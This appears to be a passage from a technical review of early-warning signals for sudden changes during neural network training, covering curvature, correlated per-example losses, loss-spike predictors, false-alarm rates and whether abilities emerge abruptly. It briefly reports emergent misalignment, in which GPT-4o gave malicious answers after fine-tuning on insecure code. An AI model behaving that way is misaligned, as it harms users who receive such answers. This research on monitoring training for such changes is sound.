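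Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness, which needs only forward passes, at public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. It fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a further 50 billion tokens of mid-training, a final stage on more carefully selected data. They had expected the rise because the learning rate was falling throughout it. The OLMo-2 model that Howe examined could copy by 21 billion tokens. If this model learned to copy as early, its induction heads formed within about the first 0.5% of pretraining, when the learning rate was still rising or had only just peaked, and the long rise in critical sharpness afterwards contains no information about their formation.

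Kalra and colleagues also found a way to measure curvature for one ability. Their measure, relative critical sharpness, is based on how far the weights can move along an update from one dataset before the loss on another dataset rises. They calculated updates for the pretrained OLMo-2 model from different mixtures of web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text was about ten times as sensitive as the losses on other tasks. The sensitivity curves for the tasks crossed at about 70% web text, which suggested that this mixture would allow the largest steps without harming any of them. When they trained the model on each mixture for 1 billion tokens, about 60% web text gave the best compromise between learning mathematics and keeping general knowledge.

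In that experiment, a curvature measurement gave early warning that the model would lose old abilities under a new data mixture. The same method could also test whether the curvature of the loss on repeated random tokens shifts during pretraining before induction heads form. The measurement might be very noisy at first, because training updates may hardly affect that loss until the heads begin to form.

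## Correlated loss fluctuations before new behaviour appears

The local learning coefficient can show that a network is changing, but not what is changing. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer propose a signal that could show both. They track the loss on each example and look for groups of examples whose losses start to rise and fall together. A new ability should affect many examples in a similar way, and their losses may become correlated before the ability works well enough to lower them.

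The theory gives good reason to expect a warning when a network's current state gradually loses stability, but much less reason to expect one when the network jumps from one stable state to another. The signal also can't show a change that affects none of the monitored examples.

### Measuring shared movement

The method records the network's loss on each of n probe examples at regular intervals. Over a sliding window of recordings, the covariance between the losses ℓ on examples i and j is

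```
C_ij = average of (ℓ_i − mean of ℓ_i)·(ℓ_j − mean of ℓ_j)
```

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of joint movement across the examples, and its eigenvalue μ is the variance of that movement. Hennick and Corlouer summarize the eigenvalues in two numbers, the spectral heat capacity (SHC) and the participation ratio (PR):

```
SHC = mean of μ² − (mean of μ)²
PR  = (sum of μ)² / (sum of μ²)
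```

The SHC is the variance of the eigenvalues, so it is high when a few patterns dominate. The PR is roughly the number of patterns that contribute. For four examples whose losses each have a variance of 1, they work out as follows:

| | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.9 between every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| SHC | 0 | 2.43 |
| PR | 4 | 1.17 |

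When all four losses rise and fall together, the average loss would also fluctuate more, so the ordinary loss curve might be enough. The best reason to track examples separately is that their losses can also move in opposite directions. If two of the losses rise whenever the other two fall, there is still one eigenvalue of 3.7 and three of 0.1, but the average loss hardly moves. This should be common near a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients of individual examples cancel out without each being zero.

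The two summaries are related by SHC = (mean of μ)² · (n/PR − 1). The SHC rises when the movement becomes concentrated in fewer patterns, but also when every loss fluctuates more. Doubling all the fluctuations multiplies the SHC by 16 and leaves the PR unchanged. A monitor should plot the total variance alongside both numbers.

The PR isn't a count of independent causes, either. Karlov and Kravatskiy point out that a point moving steadily around a circle has a PR of 2, although a single angle determines its position. A short window distorts both numbers. With 100 examples and 20 recordings, at most 19 eigenvalues can be nonzero, so the PR would be about 16 instead of 100 even if the losses were independent. Values are comparable only when they come from the same number of examples and recordings.

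Measuring 1,000 examples every 100 steps would add less than 1% to the compute of a run with 512 similar examples per batch, because the probe examples need only forward passes. Hennick and Corlouer say the leading eigenvectors can be interpreted directly, since they show which examples' losses move together. For the first few steps, before there is a window of recorded losses, they define a version that makes small random changes to the current weights and measures how the losses respond.

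### Critical slowing down

The theoretical case for a warning rests on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from disturbances as it loses stability. It appears in the simplest model of noisy training. Let x be the distance from a stable point along one direction with curvature h. Each step moves x part of the way back and adds random noise:

```
x' = (1 − ηh)·x + noise
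lag-one correlation = 1 − ηh
variance = (variance of the noise) / (1 − (1 − ηh)²)
```

The lag-one correlation is the correlation between each value of x and the next. For η = 0.1 and noise with a variance of 1, the model gives these values:

| Curvature h | Lag-one correlation | Variance of x | Steps for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 5.3 | 7 |
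| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | −0.90 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 19.9 | −0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

When the curvature falls from 1 to 0.1, the lag-one correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the variance grows about 9.5-fold. If the loss on each probe example depends roughly linearly on x, the eigenvalue for this direction grows by the same factor. Once this eigenvalue dominates the others, the SHC grows about 90-fold.

At the other end of the table, the curvature approaches the 2/η limit, which is 20 here. Each step overshoots the stable point, so x alternates in sign and the correlation approaches −1. *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals* describes the same pattern in a model of an animal population about to start alternating between high and low numbers. The lag-one correlation falls, and the correlation between values two steps apart rises.

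The variance rises both when stability fades and when steps are too long for the curvature, so the SHC can't tell the two cases apart. It ignores the order of the recordings within the window. The lag-one correlation of the leading pattern would help distinguish the two cases and takes almost no extra compute, but the losses must be recorded at every step. If they are recorded only every second step, curvatures of 1 and 19 both give a correlation of 0.81.

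The correlation would also help rule out changes in the learning rate. Suppose η rises from 0.1 to 0.4 during warm-up while h stays at 1 and the gradient noise stays the same. The variance of x grows nearly fivefold because each step adds more noise, but the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the curvature were decreasing, the correlation would rise instead.

Whether variance or lag-one autocorrelation gives the earlier warning depends on the system. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, gradually increased the heating in an air duct until the air began to oscillate violently. The autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations started, but the variance rose almost when they started. Faster heating also shortened the warning time. But *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* estimates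 that a rise in variance can be detected with 50 years of data when detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75.

Karlov and Kravatskiy tested a loss-spike alarm based on roughness, which is closely related to the lag-one correlation. For a series without a trend, roughness equals √(2(1 − correlation)), so low roughness means high correlation. Neither measure is reliable when the losses have a trend. The alarm preceded all 23 spikes, but the high correlation more likely came from the loss drifting smoothly than from critical slowing down, because a spike caused by overshooting should push the correlation towards −1.

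Ordinary learning can raise the SHC in the same way. If every probe loss falls steadily by 0.35 over the window, the trend alone gives each a variance of about 0.01, the same as random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.1. A network that gradually improves on a group of examples would therefore trigger the warning even if no phase change followed. Subtracting the trend would reduce this problem, but it might also remove the slow movements that warn of a phase change.

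Variance estimates also get less precise as a transition approaches. At a correlation of 0.9, a window of 1,000 steps estimates the variance about as well as 105 independent values would, with a typical error of 14%. At 0.99, the window is equivalent to only 10 values, and the error is about 45%. A 9.5-fold rise in variance would still be detectable, but a 50% rise might not be.

Momentum also complicates the use of autocorrelation as a warning signal. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, added inertia to a standard model of a tipping point and found that autocorrelation was always higher than without it. With strong damping, autocorrelation started close to 1 and had little room to rise.

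### Gradual and abrupt loss of stability

In a second-order phase transition, the current state gradually loses stability until it gives way, whereas in a first-order transition, the system switches between two separate states that can both stay stable. Hennick and Corlouer prove that the SHC gives early warning of second-order transitions, through critical slowing down. The proof does not show whether a particular change in a network is second-order.

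A jump between two stable states may have no detectable warning signs. Suppose the loss has two minima, each with a curvature of 1. While x stays near one of them, its correlation is 0.90 and its variance is 5.3. Eventually a chance run of noise in one direction carries x over the barrier, and neither number has to change beforehand. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) concludes that jumps caused purely by noise are not expected to follow a rise in variance and autocorrelation. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review from ecology, acknowledges that predicting such jumps may be impossible.

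Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a shift, the reverse of the usual signs. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) simulated a population in a shrinking territory. The range of sizes from which the population could recover narrowed, and the pull back to equilibrium steepened. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, as if the population were becoming more stable, yet it collapsed in all 5,000 trials. In the noisy training model, raising the curvature from 1 to 4 would cut the variance by 70%. If the barrier to another solution moved closer without changing height, a jump would become more likely while the SHC fell.

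Different types of transition can cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the tipping points that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen study, a stable state gradually weakens and then disappears, and the system jumps to a distant one. The system's variance rises before the jump. A steep accuracy curve during grokking could therefore come from a transition with or without such a rise.

The physical terms are only an analogy, because training is not a thermodynamic system. In physics, the order of a transition depends on the free energy, which describes a system in equilibrium at a given temperature. A network in training is not in equilibrium, since its noise changes with the learning rate schedule and the run usually ends before the network settles. A more direct test for slowing down would be to copy successive checkpoints, push each copy's weights slightly along a suspect direction, and check whether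 the number of steps needed to recover grows from one checkpoint to the next.

Hennick and Corlouer also expect a signal before some abrupt changes, when the optimizer has turned in a new downhill direction but has not yet moved far along it. They observed this in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, that must learn to have a product of 1, and its loss is ½(1 − ab)². If a starts at 0.01 and b at 0, with a learning rate of η = 0.1, ten steps of gradient descent bring them to about 0.015 and 0.011. They are already growing together, but the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%. By step 40 the loss has fallen by about a tenth, and most of the remaining drop happens over the next 20 steps.

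The early movement in this example arises because the network starts near a point that is unstable from the outset, not because of critical slowing down. It gives a warning because growth from a small starting value takes time. The loss changes by less than 0.1%, which is easy to see in a noiseless calculation, but minibatch noise could hide it.

### Tests on four known transitions

Hennick and Corlouer report that the signals work in four settings: deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on a broad range of tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original case, in which GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after it was fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code.

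The range of settings is encouraging, since few other signals have been tested on so many kinds of change. But researchers already knew about all of these transitions and could date them independently. Counting false alarms would also require runs in which the transition never happens.

The natural control for induction heads would again be a one-layer model. For emergent misalignment, it would be the same model fine-tuned on secure code, since any fine-tuning shifts many losses at once. For grokking, it would be runs with the same settings in which the model memorizes the data but doesn't generalize before training ends.

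Critical slowing down is visible only if something keeps disturbing the network, and full-batch grokking experiments have no sampling noise. A rise in the SHC in those experiments would have to come from oscillations or steady drift. Such a rise might still be a useful warning, but it would not be evidence for the theory.

### The probe-set problem

The SHC uses only the losses on the probe examples, so if a new ability changes none of them, the covariance matrix stays the same however much the weights reorganize. In the noisy training model, this corresponds to a direction x that affects none of the recorded losses. The variance of x could grow without limit and the monitor would not detect it.

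For simple tasks such as modular addition, a random probe set is usually enough, because a circuit that adds correctly affects nearly every problem. Language data is far more varied. If an ability matters for one example in 1,000, a random probe set of 100 examples has a 90% chance of containing no relevant examples. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 examples. Even that set would contain only about three relevant examples, which is very few for detecting whether their losses move together.

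A probe set that includes some relevant examples can still delay the warning, because unrelated fluctuations hide the important ones. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculate this effect for a measurement that mixes a weakening direction with a stable one. In their model, the variance along the weakening direction grows as 1/√d, where d is the remaining distance to the tipping point. Consider an alarm that goes off when the measured variance is 50% above its starting value. If the measurement contained only the weakening direction, the alarm would go off with 44% of the initial distance left. If it also contained a stable direction that started with ten times as much variance, the alarm would go off with only 2.4% left. An observer who ignored the stable direction would also think the tipping point was farther away than it was.

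The covariance matrix can give unrelated movements their own eigenvalues, but the SHC combines them again, and squaring them gives the largest ones the most influence. For example, if 11 probe examples produce an eigenvalue of 10 for an unrelated pattern, 1 for the important pattern and 0 for the other nine, doubling the important eigenvalue raises the SHC by just 1%. Tracking the leading eigenvalues separately would make the change much easier to see.

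Choosing what to measure is also a problem outside machine learning. *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks* calculates the largest covariance eigenvalue for selected sets of units in networks of interacting units, and uses it as a warning signal. In a language model, developers would have to choose examples for abilities the model doesn't have yet.

Emergent misalignment shows how specific the choice of probe set can be. A probe set containing only code might show that the model was learning to write insecure programs, but not that its answers to medical or financial questions were changing. To detect that change, researchers would have to suspect it before the run began and include such questions paired with harmful answers, so that a falling loss would mean the model was becoming more likely to give those answers.

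Adam's moments don't have this limitation, because every training gradient contributes to them, though their averages can hide a small circuit. Developers can't widen the SHC's coverage by regularly swapping in new probe examples, because the covariance requires the same examples throughout a window. They could instead run several fixed probe sets, one for each ability that concerns them, but the compute would grow in proportion to the number of sets.

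## How the signals compare as predictors

The best-tested warning signals predict loss spikes. Some signals change thousands of steps before grokking or circuit formation, but few studies of these events have counted false alarms. All the lead times for these events come from networks with at most 3 million parameters.

In the table, "stored" signals use numbers that Adam already keeps, and "logged" signals use the loss or a norm that training computes anyway. The rest need extra passes through the network or saved copies of the weights. A dash means there is no figure. The one new case is from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, which tests whether the gradient norm warned of loss spikes in a model with 375 billion parameters.

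| Signal and study | Cost | Event | Largest model (parameters) | Lead time (steps) | Misses | False alarms | Thresholds fixed before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated v in the first layer, Wortsman and colleagues | Stored | Loss spike | 1 billion | 1 to 8 | 2 of 30 | About 4 in 5 alarms | No |
| Gradient norm, *K2-Horizon* | Logged | Loss spike | 375 billion | At most 10 | – | – | No alarm rule |
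| Curvature along the gradient, Bai and colleagues | Extra passes | Loss spike | 10 million (187 million for one spike) | About 0 | 0 of 7 | 0 | Only the limit, from theory |
| Sharpness, Ghosh | Extra passes | Loss spike | 241 | 23 to 85 | 0 of 9 | – | Yes, from theory |
| Roughness of the loss, Karlov and Kravatskiy | Logged | Loss spike | Small transformer | Up to 500 | 0 of 23 | 2.44 per 10,000 updates | Yes |
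| Second moment v, Acharya and Dhakal | Stored | Grokking | Two layers of 128 units | – | – | – | No alarm rule |
| Early loss oscillations, Notsawo and colleagues | Logged | Grokking | 400,000 | – | – | – | No alarm rule |
| Weight norm formula, Truong and colleagues | Logged | Grokking | 220,000 | Most of the delay, with an average error of 17.7% | – | – | Yes |
| Residual of the outputs, Wang and colleagues | Forward passes | Grokking | Two-layer transformer | 1,068 (median) | 1 of 5, then 5 of 5 on other seeds | 6 of 12 runs, then 0 of 11 | Yes |
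| Commutator defect, Xu | Extra passes | Grokking | 1.5 million | 200 to 112,000 | 1 of 39 | Some, not counted | On two of three tasks |
| Gap between recent updates, Xu | Saved weights | Grokking | 1.5 million | – | 0 of 24 | – | No |
| Local learning coefficient, Hoogland and colleagues | Extra passes | Induction heads | 3 million | Under 2,000 | – | Possible in 3 of 5 runs | No |

The table leaves out the gradient noise scale and the correlated-loss signal of Hennick and Corlouer because neither seems to have a published count of hits and false alarms.

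The miss rates are not strictly comparable, because each study defines a spike differently. Ghosh counts any loss 15% above the lowest of the previous ten steps. *K2-Horizon* requires a loss more than five typical fluctuations above the recent median. Wortsman and colleagues think most of their misses were ordinary fluctuations that their definition wrongly counted as spikes. They may be right, but they made that judgement after seeing when the alarms occurred.

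### Lead times that are too short or too long

Warnings of loss spikes tend to come too late for a person to act on them. *K2-Horizon* estimated the chance of a spike beginning at each step from the gradient norm over the preceding steps, controlling for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm during the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and 1.8 in the second. Rises 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference to the odds. *K2-Horizon* does not count even a rise in the last ten steps as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

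Spikes are also so rare that nearly doubling the odds still leaves one unlikely at any given step. In the first phase, the version of the run that the team kept had 83 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one in 2,500. Multiplying those odds by 1.9 gives about one in 1,300, and even a rise of three standard deviations in the signal would give only roughly one in 370.

The alarm can come so early that it hardly narrows down when grokking will happen. On SCAN, Xu's lead times varied 140-fold, and the longest covered 97% of the run. Someone who paused training at the alarm and found nothing unusual would not know when to look again.

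A narrow range of lead times matters more than a long average lead. The weight norm formula gives a narrower range, though the training settings alone might do as well.

### Runs in which the event never happens

Many of these studies start from runs in which the event occurred and measure how often an alarm came first. That rate can be very different from how often the event follows an alarm. In the first test by Wang and colleagues, the alarm preceded grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, but it went off in ten runs, so only 40% of the alarms were followed by grokking. Five of the 17 runs grokked, so the best estimate without the alarm would have been 29%.

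The weight norm formula has the same limitation, because it assumes that a network will grok and predicts only when. Truong and colleagues also tried sparse parity, where the network must output whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of ones. There the weight norm grew instead of falling, and generalization was not delayed. An observer would have to know in advance that the formula didn't apply.

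The choice of comparison runs also affects how well a signal appears to predict grokking. Turning off weight decay is an easy way to prevent grokking, but it also changes the weights and gradients directly. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used addition modulo 97, networks with four layers failed to generalize, while networks with eight layers and residual connections grokked. When runs differ in depth or weight decay, almost any signal that responds to that difference would separate the successes from the failures, even if it could not predict grokking.

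### False alarms over a long run

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms over a long run. Karlov and Kravatskiy measured 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates for roughness. At that rate, a run of a million updates would produce 244. If the run contained five real events and the monitor caught all of them, 5 of its 249 alarms would be true, or about one in 50.

The same rule looked much better in the original experiment because spikes were common. The published rates imply 23 false alarms in about 94,000 scored updates, and there were 23 spikes, so roughly half the alarms were true. A rule can predict far better than chance, as this one did, and still be nearly useless when events are rare. Random alarms at the same rate would have given advance warning of only about 12% of the spikes.

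The contrast between spikes and new abilities could be just as large within one run. The final version of the 375-billion-parameter run had 154 spikes in 450,000 steps. At 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps, a monitor that caught every spike would raise about 110 false alarms, and 58% of its alarms would be true. If the same run contained only five important changes in ability, a monitor that caught all five at the same false alarm rate would have about 4% true alarms.

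These calculations are only illustrative, because the rate comes from slingshots in a small transformer, and Chen and colleagues associate this kind of spike mainly with grokking experiments. The rate for a language model could be much higher or lower. With five events in a million updates, the rate would have to be 0.05 per 10,000 updates for half the alarms to be true, about 49 times lower than in the experiment.

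### Finding a small circuit in a large network

A new circuit may change totals such as the squared gradient norm too little to notice. If the circuit accounts for 0.1% of that norm and its contribution doubles while everything else stays the same, the norm rises by 0.1%.

Measuring smaller parts of the network makes the change easier to see. The next table assumes a network with 12 layers that contribute equally, where a third of each layer's contribution comes from 12 equal attention heads. It also assumes that the whole circuit is in one head and that each measurement fluctuates independently by 10% from step to step. The last column gives the number of steps a monitor would need to average to reduce the random error to half the size of the change.

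| Part measured | Share of the squared gradient norm | Increase from the circuit | Steps to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100% | 0.1% | 40,000 |
| One layer | 8.3% | 1.2% | 280 |
| One attention head | 0.23% | 43% | 1 |

Over 40,000 steps, the total would almost certainly drift by more than 0.1% for other reasons. Single heads look much more promising, although their gradients would probably fluctuate by more than 10%. An induction circuit would also be split between at least two heads, and an equal split would give each an increase of about 22%.

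The disadvantage is that the monitor now has to track 144 heads. With normally distributed noise, a threshold of 2.3 standard deviations gives one signal a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check. Keeping the overall chance at 1% requires a threshold of 3.8 for 144 independent signals and 4.8 for 10,000. The 43% increase is 4.3 standard deviations, so a single measurement would pass the threshold for 144 heads but not the one for 10,000. Averaging over a few steps would reduce the noise enough for the increase to pass both.

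Real training noise has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the first phase of the 375-billion-parameter run, half the loss spikes peaked at least 17 typical fluctuations above the baseline, and the largest reached about 950. Thresholds based on a normal distribution would be far too low, so thresholds should come from long stretches of training without the event. Attention heads also change for many ordinary reasons, and a monitor would detect those changes too.

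Trying many signals on a few events creates a similar problem. Suppose a useless signal has a 50% chance of coming before any given event. It then has a 1 in 32 chance of coming before all five events in a small study. With 20 independent signals like this, there is a 47% chance that at least one comes before all five. Researchers who try 20 signals and publish the best one therefore need new training runs to show that it works.

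### Other causes of the same change

The learning rate schedule affects both the signals and the events. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* used a cosine decay schedule, and 91% of its spikes began in the first 40% of the run. In runs that held the learning rate at its peak, the share was between 43% and 67%. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the schedule explains the difference, though the smallest model also differed in size and data. In the earlier *K2-V2* run, which also used a cosine schedule, gradient norm spikes and loss spikes were both more frequent in the first half of training. This pattern doesn't show that one predicts the other, since a high learning rate could produce both.

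A new data mixture can look like a sudden change in the network. The team training the 375-billion-parameter model switched mixtures between its two training phases. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the switch and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. At the same point, the team also discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again from near zero. The loss, v and curvature could all have jumped, and nobody could have separated the causes afterwards.

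Fixed thresholds are especially unreliable after a switch like this. One of the team's alerts requires five consecutive losses above 0.95, with at least one above 0.99. About 50,000 steps into the second phase, the loss was still around 1.01, so the alert would have gone off almost continuously unless the team had adjusted it.

Batch size affects any signal that contains sampling noise. If noise dominates v, doubling the batch roughly halves v even when the network hasn't changed. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts the batch size during language model training, reports brief loss spikes when the batch grows. It attributes them to the higher learning rate that comes with a larger batch, combined with a v that still reflects the old gradients. The role of v is doubtful, because averaging over more examples makes squared gradients smaller, so an outdated v would be too large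 and would shorten the steps. The jump in the learning rate may be enough to cause the spikes, because it immediately lowers the limit on curvature.

The same measurement can mean different things under different optimizers. In Ghosh's small network, the spectral radius reached 33 under Adam but stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 under gradient descent with momentum, during the nine loss spikes and the calm period afterwards, so no single threshold could work for both optimizers.

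### What a fair test would require

A fair test requires fixing the event's definition, the alarm rule, every threshold and the maximum lead time for an alarm before looking at the test runs. Without a limit on lead time, an alarm early in training would count as a warning of almost any later event.

The test runs should include new settings as well as new random seeds. Karlov and Kravatskiy also built detectors for deliberate changes to training, such as freezing layers. One caught 27 of 28 changes in new runs of the image classifier it was designed for. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, they fitted a detector to one network and applied it unchanged to other settings. It caught only 26 of 87 changes and raised false alarms in 10 of 58 comparison runs.

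Repeated attempts at the same stretch of training should not count as separate tests. When the *K2-Horizon* team resumed its largest run from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. The attempts started from the same checkpoint, so a rule that predicted all five spikes would have predicted the same event five times.

The comparison runs should never produce the event, but should use the same schedule, batch size, data and optimizer as the runs that do. Where that is impossible, the experimenters could shift the schedule in some runs so that the event comes at a different learning rate. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05 per 10,000 updates, they would also need about 600,000 event-free updates with no false alarms.

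Every signal should be compared with two simple rules, one that uses only the training loss and one that uses only the step number and the settings. These rules are hard to beat, as the results on slingshots and SCAN showed. But Howe's previous-token head gave a warning so much earlier than the loss did that it would justify the extra measurement.

A test of whether a signal predicts a new ability would need to measure the ability directly, at closely spaced checkpoints, and check that the change persists. The loss can't reliably show when an ability changes. In one of the smaller *K2-Horizon* models, scores on two benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the loss.

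Finally, a second group should repeat the test with its own code and models. It should use the original alarm rule unchanged, because retuning the thresholds would leave open whether the rule works on unseen runs.

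## Whether abilities appear suddenly in large training runs

An early warning signal is useful only if training produces sudden changes. Within single training runs, researchers have documented such changes in simple copying and pattern skills, in how a 32-billion-parameter model answers certain prompts, and in cheating during reinforcement learning. Broader skills usually improve gradually, or jump when developers change the training data.

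### Jumps between models of different size

Much of the debate about sudden abilities is about differences between small and large models rather than changes during a single training run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. A jump between sizes makes the next model's abilities hard to forecast, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happens during a run, because the larger model may have improved slowly throughout its training.

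Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all L tokens right is then p^L. For a 20-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
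|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |

The number of errors falls steadily, but the success rate roughly triples from each row to the next. A small test makes the rise look even sharper, because a model with a 1.2% success rate has about a 30% chance of solving none of 100 questions.

The apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic performance became smooth curves when Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of requiring exact answers. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps.

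The same arithmetic applies within a run. If every token becomes slightly more reliable, success on long answers can rise sharply without any new circuit, and there would be no reorganization to detect in the optimizer state. The jump could still matter for safety, because the model becomes about 30 times more likely to complete a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. Developers could predict the jump by tracking the accuracy of single steps.

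### Variation between seeds and thresholds of loss

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model with random weights, using 80 different seeds. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions, which come from a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The 80 models split into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models didn't give valid answers, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

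When Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy, the models still formed separate clusters. The training loss formed only one cluster, so it could not have shown which models had learned to answer. With a single run per model size, a gradual increase in the share of successful seeds can also look like a sudden jump.

However, the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned the answer format, not in how much it knew. They also come from results at the end of training, so they don't show how quickly any one model learned the format.

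Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed checkpoints within training runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. Scores on MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and the GSM8K maths word problems stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct choice also began to rise at a threshold. Once above chance, however, the scores climbed gradually, without a jump.

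*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) also found that models of different sizes gained recall abilities at similar values of the loss. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and a related one at slightly over 0.1. If such thresholds are reliable, developers could predict when an ability will appear by extrapolating the loss curve, and an optimizer signal would have to give better predictions than this method to be useful.

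But a threshold is known only after some model has crossed it, and the value of 2.2 applies only to one corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Du and colleagues also compared models of different sizes rather than runs of the same model with different seeds. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that two runs with similar training losses can produce models with different abilities.

### Smooth curves made of sharp transitions

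A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden learning. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn many separate skills, each abruptly, starting with the most common. They demonstrated this on a toy task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and some subtasks were much more common than others:

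```
frequency of the k-th most common subtask ∝ k^(−1.4)
loss remaining after n subtasks ∝ n^(−0.4), for n well below 500
```

The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but at a different time for each, so the average loss fell smoothly. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the data and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. Learning the hundredth cuts its own loss from 0.69, the loss from random guessing, to zero, but lowers the average loss by only 0.0004.

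Any statistic averaged over the whole network has the same weakness. For example, a small circuit barely changes the total gradient norm. Also, if a network is always learning some skill, an alarm that detects any kind of reorganization would be correct almost all the time and therefore useless. A monitor would need to distinguish the changes that matter.

Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in real text than in the toy task. In Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes. Only some tokens improved at a single size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one skill.

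In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden transitions within a training run. They split the change in each example's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, then grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes. In a network that learned three-digit addition, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Splitting the curves by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit.

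They took their directions from the Hessian, but suggest that the optimizer's rescaling values could supply them instead, which would let Adam's v help find hidden changes. The method can't yet be used during training because it chooses the directions using checkpoints from the whole run. It also dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point.

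### Simple skills in small language models

The clearest evidence of sudden learning within a run comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The tasks included copying a string, continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds, and some small models never learned certain tasks.

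Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after a jump into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network must already have been nearly ready, so a monitor would have had to detect a change in a few attention heads.

However, each task was a single prompt, and similar prompts jumped at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. This helps explain why *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found largely consistent benchmark scores across seeds in the same models.

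Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether statistics of the weights could identify bad runs. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes and ended with unusually low scores. Their weight statistics departed from the usual sequence long before the scores fell. But predicting a run's final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the early departures preceded training failures, not new abilities.

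Howe found that five Pythia models first showed the ability to copy repeated random sequences at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint was at about 1.1 billion, so the token counts at which the models gained this ability could have differed by nearly a factor of two. The smallest model later lost part of the ability, with its prefix-matching score falling from 0.93 to 0.36. A monitor may therefore need to detect losses of ability as well as gains.

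### Reversals in a model with 32 billion parameters

Sudden changes also occur in a much larger model, OLMo3-32B. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of the model simple addition and subtraction problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on. The answer to the final problem broke this pattern, so the model had to do the arithmetic to get it right. It answered 81% of these final problems correctly after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

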